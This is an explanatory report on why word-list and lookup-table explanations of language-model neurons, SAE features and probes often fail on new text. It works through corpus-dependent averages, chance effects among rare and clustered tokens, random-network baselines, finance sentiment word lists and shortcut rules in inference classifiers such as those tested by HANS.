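# Why word-level explanations of neural networks often fail on new text

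## What a token-level explanation claims, and when it can carry over to new text

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. For language models, the networks behind chatbots and machine translation, a popular kind of explanation is a list of words. A researcher picks one small part of the network, finds the words on which it responds most strongly, and gives the part a name such as "criminal law" or "song titles". These explanations are easy to make and read, but they fail fairly often on a different kind of text, mostly because of simple arithmetic about averages.

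### The basic terms

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One word can correspond to several tokens. For example, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that "on" often has four, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. A corpus is a collection of text on which someone runs the model. A token's context is the surrounding text that the model also takes into account. GPT models use everything before the token, while BERT, an older model from Google, uses the text on both sides.

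A neuron is the smallest computing part of the network. It multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The output at one position in a text is the neuron's activation there. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treats a single neuron as the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

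A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE as an encoder that turns the activations at each token into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises too many nonzero numbers at once. Each position in the list is a feature. In this report, "unit" means a neuron, a direction or a feature.

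A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes probes for linguistic properties such as part of speech. Like a unit, a probe produces a number for each token or text, so what is true of the units behind a word list is also true of probes.

### How a word list comes about

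The researcher runs the model over the whole corpus and records the unit's activation at every position. The next step is to average those activations separately for each token, sort the tokens by their average, and look at the top of the list. If it reads "indicted, prosecutor, charge, bail", the unit gets the label "criminal law". (The other common procedure is to collect top-activating examples, the texts on which the unit is most active, and look for what they share.)

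*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) classifies procedures of this sort as corpus-based methods, as opposed to methods that train a probe. It also notes that the same word can produce different activations in different contexts. The averaging step removes these differences.

The ranking of a neuron's top tokens also depends on how the activations are averaged. *TopK Language Models* (2025) adds up a neuron's activations over all occurrences of a token and divides by the number of tokens in the entire corpus. This gives the token's mean activation multiplied by its share of the corpus, so a common token with a moderate activation can outrank a rare token with a strong one. The ranking can therefore change in a new corpus just because some tokens are rarer there, even if the neuron responds to each token as before. Dividing by the token's own count avoids this problem,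 but still doesn't account for context.

A word list is vague because it gives no activation values and leaves out the thousands of lower-ranked tokens. The strict version is a lookup table, which assigns each token one number and predicts that activation wherever the token occurs. Both are token-level explanations, which imply that one can predict the unit's activation from which tokens are present, without looking at the context.

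### Why the average belongs to the corpus

Write f(t, c) for the unit's activation on token t in context c. The trained network fixes f. The same token in the same context gives the same number, whichever corpus the text came from. Write P(c | t) for the share of t's occurrences in corpus P that have context c. The mean activation for the token is then

m(t, P) = Σ_c f(t, c) · P(c | t)

where the sum runs over all contexts. Only the first factor describes the network. The second describes the corpus, and a word list mixes the two.

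Now take a second corpus, Q. The change in the token's mean is

m(t, Q) − m(t, P) = Σ_c f(t, c) · (Q(c | t) − P(c | t))

This difference is sure to be zero in two cases. The first is when f does not depend on context. It then has a single value for the token and comes out of the sum, leaving the sum of all the shares in Q minus the sum of all the shares in P, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The second is when both corpora use the token in the same contexts equally often, so every difference in the brackets is zero, whatever the values of f. Otherwise, the means agree only if rises in some contexts happen to cancel falls in others.

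For the condition about contexts to hold, the two corpora need to match only in the mix of those aspects of context that the unit responds to, such as the sense of the word. It can't require identical contexts, because two corpora hardly ever have the same thousand words before the same token.

Suppose a unit's activation on "charge" is 1 when the word means an accusation and 0 otherwise. In a news corpus where 90% of the uses have that sense, the mean activation is 0.9, and "charge" sits near the top of the word list. In a physics forum, only 10% of the uses have that sense, and most of the others are about electricity. The mean there is 0.1, so the word drops off the list even though the network hasn't changed. A researcher who started with the forum would have had little reason to connect the unit with "charge".

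The formula also limits how much a token's mean activation can change between corpora. The change is at most the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activations on that token, multiplied by the share of the token's occurrences that would have to switch context to turn one corpus into the other. For "charge", the difference is 1 and the share is 80%, so the drop of 0.8 is the largest possible.

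The numbers for "charge" are invented, but real words behave this way too. *Domain Adaptation for Named Entity Recognition in Online Media with Word Embeddings* (2016) compared word senses across types of news. "Tackle" always meant "solve" in finance text, but only 30% of the time in sports text, where it mostly referred to a move in American football. A unit that responded only to the solving sense would have a mean of 1 in the finance text and 0.3 in the sports text.

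None of this matters to somebody who only wants to describe one corpus, but interpretability researchers usually want more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first came out in 2024, raises the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. For that, the analysis has to hold out of distribution, on kinds of text other than those it was based on. The study reports some encouraging early results, such as features trained only on text that also responded sensibly to images, but warns against inferring much from them.

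### Units that ignore context, and units that do not

Some units nearly ignore context. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. The most common type they found activates approximately if and only if the current token is one particular word or part of a word. A lookup table is a fair description of f for these neurons, and there is no obvious reason for it to fail on a new corpus.

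Other neurons in the same study followed something else. One responded to whether the previous token contained a comma, some followed the position in the text, and one was active only in medical writing. You could still make a word list for any of these neurons. The comma neuron's list would contain the words that tend to follow commas in that corpus, and a patient reader could probably find a theme in them.

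A direct check is to hold the token fixed and change the text around it. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) replaces an earlier token with meaningless padding and measures the neuron's activation again. A large drop means the activation depends on the earlier token as well.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) removed the context entirely. They fed tokens to GPT-2 small one at a time, with only a beginning-of-text marker in front, and recorded which features became active. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in one widely used set of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Token-level explanations therefore look promising for many of these features. However, a lone token is only one context, and a rather artificial one. A feature that is active on "charge" by itself may be inactive on the same word in a sentence about electrons.

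### How much a lookup table can explain

The dependence on context has a standard measure. Take all the activations of a unit in one corpus and split their variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean, into two parts:

total variance = variance between the token means + average variance within each token

The between-token part is the variance of the token means, weighted by how often each token occurs. The within-token part is the variance that remains once the token is known, and it comes entirely from context. Under squared error, the best single prediction for a token is its mean, so the between-token share of the total variance is the most any lookup table can explain in that corpus.

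This ceiling in one corpus can be a poor guide to the ceiling in another, as the "charge" example shows. Suppose the word makes up one token in a hundred in both corpora (far too many, but the shares barely depend on it), and the unit is silent on every other token. In the news corpus the between-token share is about 90%, which most researchers would count as an excellent fit. In the physics forum it is about 10%, even for a table made from the forum itself. The news table does much worse there. It predicts 0.9 for every "charge" and misses by 0.9 nine times out of ten, so its average squared error is about seven times the total variance. Predicting the same overall average for every token would be better.

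Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured shares of this kind in a model that translated English into Spanish. Token identity explained 96% of the variance of one neuron. For another, it explained 10%, while position in the sentence explained 92%. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because some words tend to appear in certain places in a sentence. For a third neuron, they were 48% for token and 77% for position. These figures were all measured on United Nations documents, where many words presumably have one official meaning. Gurnee and colleagues used a two-group version of the same calculation. They divided positions in the text into those that fit a proposed explanation and those that did not, and measured how much of the variance this split accounted for.

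Two published results on whole activation vectors, as opposed to single units, seem to conflict but can both be true because they measure different things. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured how much of the variance in a word's vectors across many contexts one fixed vector could explain. The average was under 5% in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an earlier model called ELMo. Dooms and Wilhelm found that vectors inside several models are very close in angle to the vector that some single token, often the current one, produces on its own. The 5% covers only the variation among occurrences of one word and leaves out whatever those occurrences have in common, so it is neither the between-token share nor a limit on how much a lookup table can explain.

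Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the contextual part further. They write the vector for "walk" used as a verb as the sum of an overall mean, a part shared by all uses of "walk", a part shared by verbs in general, and a remainder specific to "walk" as a verb. A lookup table can store the part shared by all uses of "walk" but cannot represent the remainder, which was present in all six pretrained models they examined and grew from layer to layer. This growth fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that single-word neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and it suggests that word lists should be trusted less for units deeper in the network.

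Adding a little information about the context sometimes makes a token-level explanation much more complete. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) grouped a model's internal vectors by both the current token and the task that the text called for. Late in the text, the two together accounted for most of the variance in the vectors.

### Three failures that look alike

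When a word rule stops working on new text, people tend to say that the explanation "did not generalise", a phrase that covers at least three different situations.

The rule may never have described the model. A token that occurs four times in the corpus can have a high mean by chance, and a person who reads the top twenty tokens will often find a theme anyway. Such a rule should fail on fresh text from the same source, so a researcher can detect the problem without a second corpus.

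A rule may also fail on new text because it described the model well only in the contexts of one corpus, as with the "charge" unit. More news articles would keep confirming that unit's rule, and only text from a different source would show its limits. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the equivalent in BERT a dataset-level concept, meaning a direction that carries a meaning only in the region of the model's activation space where the texts of one corpus lie. In their work, neuron 221 seemed to stand for song titles on one corpus and for historical events on another.

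In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) make a related distinction between faithfulness, which is whether a concept represents what the neuron really computes, and stability, which is whether the same concept comes out on different collections of test inputs. They estimate stability with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the data at hand and repeating the analysis on each. This guards well against flukes but only weakly against corpus-bound rules, because every sample drawn from a news corpus has about the same 90-to-10 mix of senses as the whole corpus.

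In the remaining situation, the explanation is correct but the word no longer predicts the true label. For example, a classifier might flag any text containing "charge" as crime reporting. The rule "flags texts with 'charge'" describes it perfectly both on news and on the physics forum, where it flags posts about electrons. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, cites a case from McCoy and colleagues. They found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another could score well on standard test sets while relying on shortcuts in sentence structure, which failed on examples built to expose them. An explanation that identified the shortcut would have been accurate on both the old and new examples, and would have predicted the models' errors.

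The classifier's accuracy on new text alone cannot distinguish this case from a bad explanation, because accuracy falls in both. Telling them apart requires comparing the rule's predictions with the model's output, not with the true labels. In this case the classifier needs fixing rather than the explanation, and the explanation is the best guide to fixing it.

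## Why a word list can look meaningful when it is not

A word list can have a clear theme even when the unit has nothing to do with that theme. Most of the reasons are elementary statistics, and they are easiest to see by working out what the word list would look like for a unit that outputs pure noise.

### Rare tokens reach the top by luck

Suppose a unit's activations are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 10,000 different tokens each occur exactly three times in the corpus. Each token's mean activation is then the average of three of these numbers, so the 10,000 means scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

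The top 20 tokens are the highest 0.2% of these means. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest 0.2% average 3.17 standard deviations above the centre. The unit therefore seems very active on these 20 tokens, at about 1.8 standard deviations (3.17 × 0.58) above its overall average. In a second corpus, the same tokens average about 0 because they made the list by chance.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Whatever somebody picks for an extreme first measurement will usually look less extreme in a second one, since the picking favours measurements with lucky errors. A milder form occurs when the tokens really do differ. Write τ² for the variance of the true token means, σ² for the variance of the activation within a token, and n for the number of occurrences. If a token's measured mean lies some distance above the overall average, then on fresh text from the same source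 one should expect only a fraction of that distance:

expected distance = measured distance × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

This again assumes bell curves. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.43 for a token seen three times and 0.99 for a token seen 300 times. A measured value of 1.8 would fall to about 0.8 for the rare token and stay at about 1.8 for the common one.

Rare tokens can also displace better ones from the list. If the noise corpus also contained a token that occurred 300 times and had a true mean of 1, its measured mean would be close to 1, and around 400 of the rare tokens would score higher by chance. Ignoring tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences would remove most of the problem, because even with 10,000 noise tokens seen 50 times each, the top 20 would average only 0.45. But most of a vocabulary is rare, so the cut-off would also exclude much of what the list might have contained.

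### Searching through thousands of units

Researchers usually search many units, which makes it more likely that some lists will look meaningful by chance. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tokens have to do with cooking. About one in a thousand random top-20 lists contains at least three of them, which is rare enough to impress anyone who looks at a single neuron. Across 10,000 noise neurons, though, about ten lists will have at least three cooking words, and a reader would accept other themes too. With 50 themes of that size, we can expect about 500 lists with at least three matching words and 20 with at least four. Someone who browses all the lists and writes up the best few could easily end up reporting noise.

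Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a version of this search on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They froze an SAE's encoder at random values and trained only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold. For each of several concepts, such as sentiment or the topic of a news story, they picked the feature, out of tens of thousands, that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. A simple classifier using only that feature reached an accuracy of 0.65 in one setting, compared with 0.70 for a fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that with so many features, some will match a concept by chance.

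This is a different kind of luck from that of the rare tokens. The standard version of this test measures accuracy on held-out examples, so a feature that only fit sampling noise would have dropped to 0.50. A random direction happened to line up with sentiment in these texts, and it also does so in other texts of the same kind.

### Words come in clusters

The calculations above treat every occurrence of a token as independent, which is badly wrong for text. If a document mentions Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler in the 1980s, with probability p, independence would make the probability of two mentions about p². Church (2000) found in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* that it is closer to p/2, so a document that mentions him once has about an even chance of mentioning him again. With p = 0.01, the probability of two mentions is then about 1 in 200, fifty times the 1 in 10,000 implied by independence.

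A word list can look meaningful when it is not because activations within one document tend to resemble each other. If a medical article mentions a drug ten times, Gurnee and colleagues' medical-writing neuron is likely to be active on many of the mentions, but it may be inactive on every mention of the same drug in a news story.

Write ρ for the correlation between a unit's activations on two occurrences of a token in the same document, and suppose each document that contains the token contains it m times. The variance of the sum of m activations has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of occurrences. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

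(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance if occurrences were independent. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger clustering makes the variance. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so a token that occurs 30 times across three documents carries as much information as about eight independent occurrences. If all 10,000 tokens in the noise example were clustered this way, the top 20 would average about 1.1, compared with 0.6 under independence.

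Longer documents add little evidence. However often a token occurs in one document, those occurrences provide no more evidence than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 3.3 in this example. A word list should therefore require a token to appear in a minimum number of documents, rather than a minimum number of times.

### What a significance test counts

The usual tests of statistical significance are little use for judging a word's score, as Kilgarriff (2005) shows in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*. He took the 820 texts of at least 20,000 words in the written part of the British National Corpus and randomly split them into two corpora of 410 texts each, so any difference between the corpora was due to chance. He then ran a chi-squared test on every word.

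For each word, this test compares the observed count O in a corpus with the count E expected if the word were equally common in both corpora. It uses the error term (|O − E| − 0.5)²/E. If Kilgarriff had shuffled individual words between the corpora, this term would have averaged 0.5, and only 0.5% of words would have exceeded his strict threshold, which is 3.94 on this scale. He shuffled whole texts instead, and the term averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words. The average stayed above the threshold in every frequency band down to about the 10,000th word, and even in the band of the rarest words it was 1.15.

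Kilgarriff argues that because nobody writes at random, the assumption of randomness is always false, and a test will detect this given enough data. He uses supermarket purchases as an example. There is no obvious reason why people who buy cat food should also buy shoe polish, and a thousand shopping trips would reveal no link. A billion trips probably would, because the weather or the day of the week slightly affects both purchases. On this view, a significant result mostly reflects the amount of data. Hofland and Johansson had earlier compared British with American English and marked virtually all common words as different. Kilgarriff would not be surprised if, with new texts, a common word they found more often in one variety appeared more often in the other.

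His experiment also supports a narrower diagnosis, that the tests went wrong because they counted every word as an independent draw. He assigned the texts at random, so there was no real difference to find at the level of texts. Dividing the average error term by 0.5 gives a rough design effect of about 37 for the ten most common words. In texts of 20,000 words, a correlation of less than 0.002 between word positions is enough to produce a design effect that large.

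Lijffijt and colleagues, in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, recommend tests that treat each text as one observation. A researcher can compute a word's frequency in each text and compare the two sets of frequencies, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole texts. For a neuron, the equivalent would be to average the activation on a token within each document, then compare documents. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, similarly uses a "library metaphor" in which the randomness comes from the selection of the corpus.

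Koplenig (2019) goes further and argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests, because collections of naturally occurring text do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language. Even if researchers keep using these tests, a test that counts documents supports conclusions only about more documents of the same kind.

### A corpus supplies its own themes

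Even if chance determines which rare tokens reach the top of a noise unit's list, the list will tend to reflect the subject of the corpus they come from. Suppose 1% of the rare tokens in a general web corpus are medical, compared with 40% in a corpus of hospital notes. A top 20 drawn at random from the rare tokens would contain an average of 0.2 medical words in the first corpus and eight in the second. A reader of the second list would reasonably label the neuron "medicine", but would label the same neuron "law" if the list came from a corpus of court rulings.

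Clustering makes the words at the top of the list even more closely related. Suppose two rare tokens each occur three times, all in the same document, and ρ is again 0.3, now for any two positions in a document. Each token's mean has a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/3, or 0.53. The 0.3 comes from the document they share, so their means have a correlation of 0.3/0.53, or 0.56. If one token reaches the top of the list, the other has a good chance of doing so too.

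A neuron's word list may contain "hive", "apiary", "brood" and "nectar" only because a single article about beekeeping scored highly throughout. The words share a theme because they come from the same article, but the neuron could have been responding to the article's layout or to its being written as a set of instructions. A reader could not tell from the list alone whether the neuron responds to beekeeping, but would notice the single source fairly quickly by checking which documents the words came from.

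### Shrinking the scores of rare words

People who compare word use between two groups of texts have the same trouble with rare words, and one popular remedy comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. Their method adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups before comparing them. These additions, called the prior, pull small counts towards "no difference".

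To apply the method to a neuron, let group i be the text where the neuron is active and group j the text where it is not. For a word w, write y_i and y_j for its counts in the two groups, n_i and n_j for the total numbers of tokens, α_w for the imaginary count of the word, and α_0 for the sum of the imaginary counts over all words. The log-odds ratio with the prior is

δ_w = log[(y_i + α_w) / (n_i + α_0 − y_i − α_w)] − log[(y_j + α_w) / (n_j + α_0 − y_j − α_w)]

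Its variance is approximately

v_w = 1/(y_i + α_w) + 1/(y_j + α_w)

and the method ranks words by z_w = δ_w / √v_w, the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty.

Suppose both groups have 100,000 tokens. A rare word occurs three times in one and never in the other, while a common word occurs 300 times in one and 150 times in the other. Without a prior, the rare word's log-odds ratio is infinite, so it tops the list. A prior can be added as 10,000 imaginary tokens in each group, divided among the words according to their overall frequency. This adds 0.15 to the rare word's count in each group and 22.5 to the common word's.

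| | Rare word (3 against 0) | Common word (300 against 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds ratio δ | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation √v | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Score z | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The common word now ranks first, mostly because the method divides by the uncertainty. (For mean activations, the nearest equivalent is to multiply each token's distance from the overall average by the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) given above.)

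Shrinkage only partly solves the problem. The variance formula treats occurrences as independent, which inflates the score. With a design effect of 3.7, the common word's score should be 3.5 instead of 6.6. More importantly, shrinkage doesn't correct for real differences between corpora. For the "charge" unit, using a hundred times as much news text would multiply the word's z-score by about ten, but the word would still drop off the list on the physics forum.

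### Readers find a theme anyway

Even when the words are ranked carefully, someone still has to name the list, and people tend to see patterns too readily. Annotators working with Bolukbasi and colleagues saw them even in random sentences. Language models now do much of the naming, in a procedure called automatic interpretability. One model reads a feature's top-activating examples and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the explanation is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. A high score does not necessarily mean that the feature captures something the network has learned.

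Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each. One version was the trained model. In two others, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. A fourth was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every input embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

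The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write and score explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In the main test, the scoring model was given texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to classify whether the marks were in the right places. A second test, which asked only whether the feature was active somewhere in a text, gave similar results. The scores for random and trained networks were much closer to each other than to the scores for the control. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar.

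One feature from a fully random network was active on the fragment "Stark" in texts about Starkville, Tony Stark and a company named Stark Raving Solutions. The explanation was that it stood for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another feature was active on "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, and the explaining model labeled it as nouns and adjectives found in various contexts. Both explanations missed the simple rule visible in the marked tokens, which was that each feature was active on a particular fragment.

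That simple rule also distinguished random networks from trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low when one token accounts for nearly all of the activation and high when many tokens contribute. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it mostly stayed low, so features in late layers were no more abstract than those in early layers. The random networks' features also became harder to explain as their entropy rose. Only the trained models had features that were active on many tokens and still had accurate explanations. For example, a trained feature in layer 8 was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

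So the random networks were full of token detectors, because a random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, and an SAE can pick that up. A lookup table would describe the "Stark" feature well on almost any corpus. The good scores are therefore partly deserved, but they measure word recognition, which takes no training. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why the structure may survive. The input may already be a sparse mixture of many elements, which random weights preserve, or random weights may themselves make activations sparser. Their small simulations gave some support to both, and they left open which matters more.

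### Later work on random baselines

Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of the paper. The first version suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, focuses on the scores. It argues that a high average score is not enough to prove that SAEs capture what training adds, but it does not claim that they miss it. Heap and colleagues also call their entropy analysis preliminary, and their experiments cover one family of models and one source of text.

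*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, compared a trained and a random Pythia model, each with a billion parameters. The trained model did slightly better on automatic interpretability, but the random one did better on a test of whether removing a few features disrupts one concept and leaves others alone. The paper warns that comparisons between different models can mislead. The raw interpretability scores also need a baseline. The scoring model is given 14 texts per feature, ten of them drawn at random, so it would be right on about 71% of them if it always answered "inactive".

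Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their headline comparison, a partly random SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the partly random SAE's encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was free to learn. Only its decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

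The choice of corpus affects these scores as well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation, and compared their effects with that of changing the type of SAE. These evaluation choices accounted for most of the variance in scores. A small gap between two SAEs, or between a trained and a random network, is hard to interpret if a different corpus could have reversed it.

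Retraining the SAE may be a more useful check than the score. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Many features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group appeared in almost none. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for the unstable features and 11.3% of those for the stable ones. Removing unstable features made little difference to the model's predictions. Plenty of stable features also followed single words or tight groups of synonyms, so a word-level explanation does not prove that a feature is unstable. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the explanations again scored highly, but the features did not recur from run to run.

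## Word rules in sentiment lists and text classifiers

A word rule can fail on new text even when there is no neural network to misunderstand. Finance researchers often measure a document's tone by counting how many of its words are on a fixed list of negative words. Such a list is a lookup table that marks each word as negative or not. The rule is fully known, so if the count misleads, the problem must be the link between the words and the tone.

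### Counting negative words in company filings

In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested a popular list of negative words on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. The list came from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which researchers had developed for psychology and sociology. Words that are typically not negative in finance made up 73.8% of the occurrences that the list counted as negative. For example, "liability" is an ordinary accounting term, and "vice" usually refers to a vice-president. Six words ("tax", "costs", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up about 23% of the count. The 73.8% depends on Loughran and McDonald's judgement of how companies normally use each word, since nobody could read every occurrence in 2.5 billion words.

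Most of these words only add noise, but some also reveal a company's industry. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in the filings of coal and precious-metal companies, and it accounted for over a quarter of the negative count in one mining company's 1999 report. "Cancer" was the tenth most common in the filings of drug companies. A count that includes these words could be correlated with share prices because of differences between industries, even if tone is unrelated to prices.

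To replace the Harvard list, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the filings and chose 2,337 that usually have a negative meaning in business. About half were also on the Harvard list, which they had expanded to include other forms of each word. The words that weren't on it included "restated", "litigation" and "felony". Companies whose filings had a higher share of words from the new list had lower stock returns in the four days from the filing date, while the share of words from the Harvard list had no consistent relationship with returns.

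However, reweighting the words made the old list work about as well. Loughran and McDonald multiplied each word's score by log(N/df), where N is the number of filings and df is the number that contain the word. A word in 95% of filings gets a factor of 0.05, compared with 3.0 for a word in 5% of them. This nearly removes words like "tax" without anyone having to decide what they mean. With these weights, both lists had a significant and almost identical relationship with returns, although the regressions explained less than 3% of the variation. The weighting is less likely to help with words like "mine", which are concentrated in a few industries, so Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list.

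The new list had less of an advantage on other text. For news stories, its correlation with same-day returns was −0.044, against −0.039 for the Harvard list. Negative words can also predict opposite outcomes in different kinds of text. Tetlock and colleagues had found that more negative words in news stories preceded worse earnings relative to analysts' forecasts. Loughran and McDonald found that more negative words in company filings preceded better earnings relative to forecasts, whichever list they used. They suggest that managers may have been trying to lower expectations, which journalists have no reason to do.

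Finance researchers have had similar trouble with other general-purpose tools. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) describes a later study that examined more than 77,000 annual reports and found the Diction software unsuitable for measuring their tone.

### Words that give away the label

A text classifier learns its word rules from labelled examples, so it can pick up any habit of the people who wrote them. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, where a classifier reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral) if the premise is true.

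Two large corpora for natural language inference are SNLI, whose premises are mostly photo captions, and MultiNLI, which covers several genres. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It should have done no better than guessing, because judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires seeing both.

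| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The workers had left clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts. To make a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". For a neutral hypothesis, they added plausible details such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason introduced by "because". For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

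Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. They added 100 to the counts to keep rare words from ranking at the top. The top five words for entailment in SNLI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". In MultiNLI they were "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various", so the two lists had no word in common. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Negation seems to carry over better, since earlier work that Gururangan and colleagues cite found it highly predictive in SICK, another inference corpus.

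The hypothesis-only classifier lost only 1.6 percentage points on genres it had not seen. The subject matter was new, but crowd workers still wrote the hypotheses in the same way, so many of the clues remained. A test on new text can therefore miss a shortcut if the new text was produced in the same way as the old.

These results show that the clues exist, but a classifier that reads both sentences could still ignore them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three classifiers that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests that these classifiers used the clues too, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

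### The HANS test

A stricter check is to write examples on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with a test set called HANS. It targets three rules that a classifier could use to predict entailment:

- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
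- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not mean that the actor danced.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" leaves open whether the artist slept.

Lexical overlap is a pure word rule because it ignores word order, while the other two add some structure. All three usually work on MultiNLI. In its training set, 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it.

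McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule from templates. The rule gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They then tested four classifiers that had trained on MultiNLI. BERT was the best of these on MultiNLI itself, with an accuracy of 84%. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was:

| Rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
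|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

People's errors did not follow this pattern. Crowd workers scored 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

This is a clear case of a rule that describes the classifier well even though it no longer gives the right answer. The overlap rule predicts entailment for all 10,000 of its pairs, which is correct for half of them. BERT answered "entailment" for 95% of one half and 84% of the other, so the rule matched BERT's answer about 90% of the time. (A rule that said "entailment" for every input would have matched BERT equally well on HANS, but it would have done badly on MultiNLI, where BERT gave mostly correct answers across three labels.)

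The match isn't perfect, since BERT correctly rejected 39% of the false hypotheses when the premise named two people joined by "and". It rejected none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

Changing the training examples largely fixed the problem. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of this gain probably came from memorising templates. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, where relying on word overlap again gave the wrong answer, BERT improved from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

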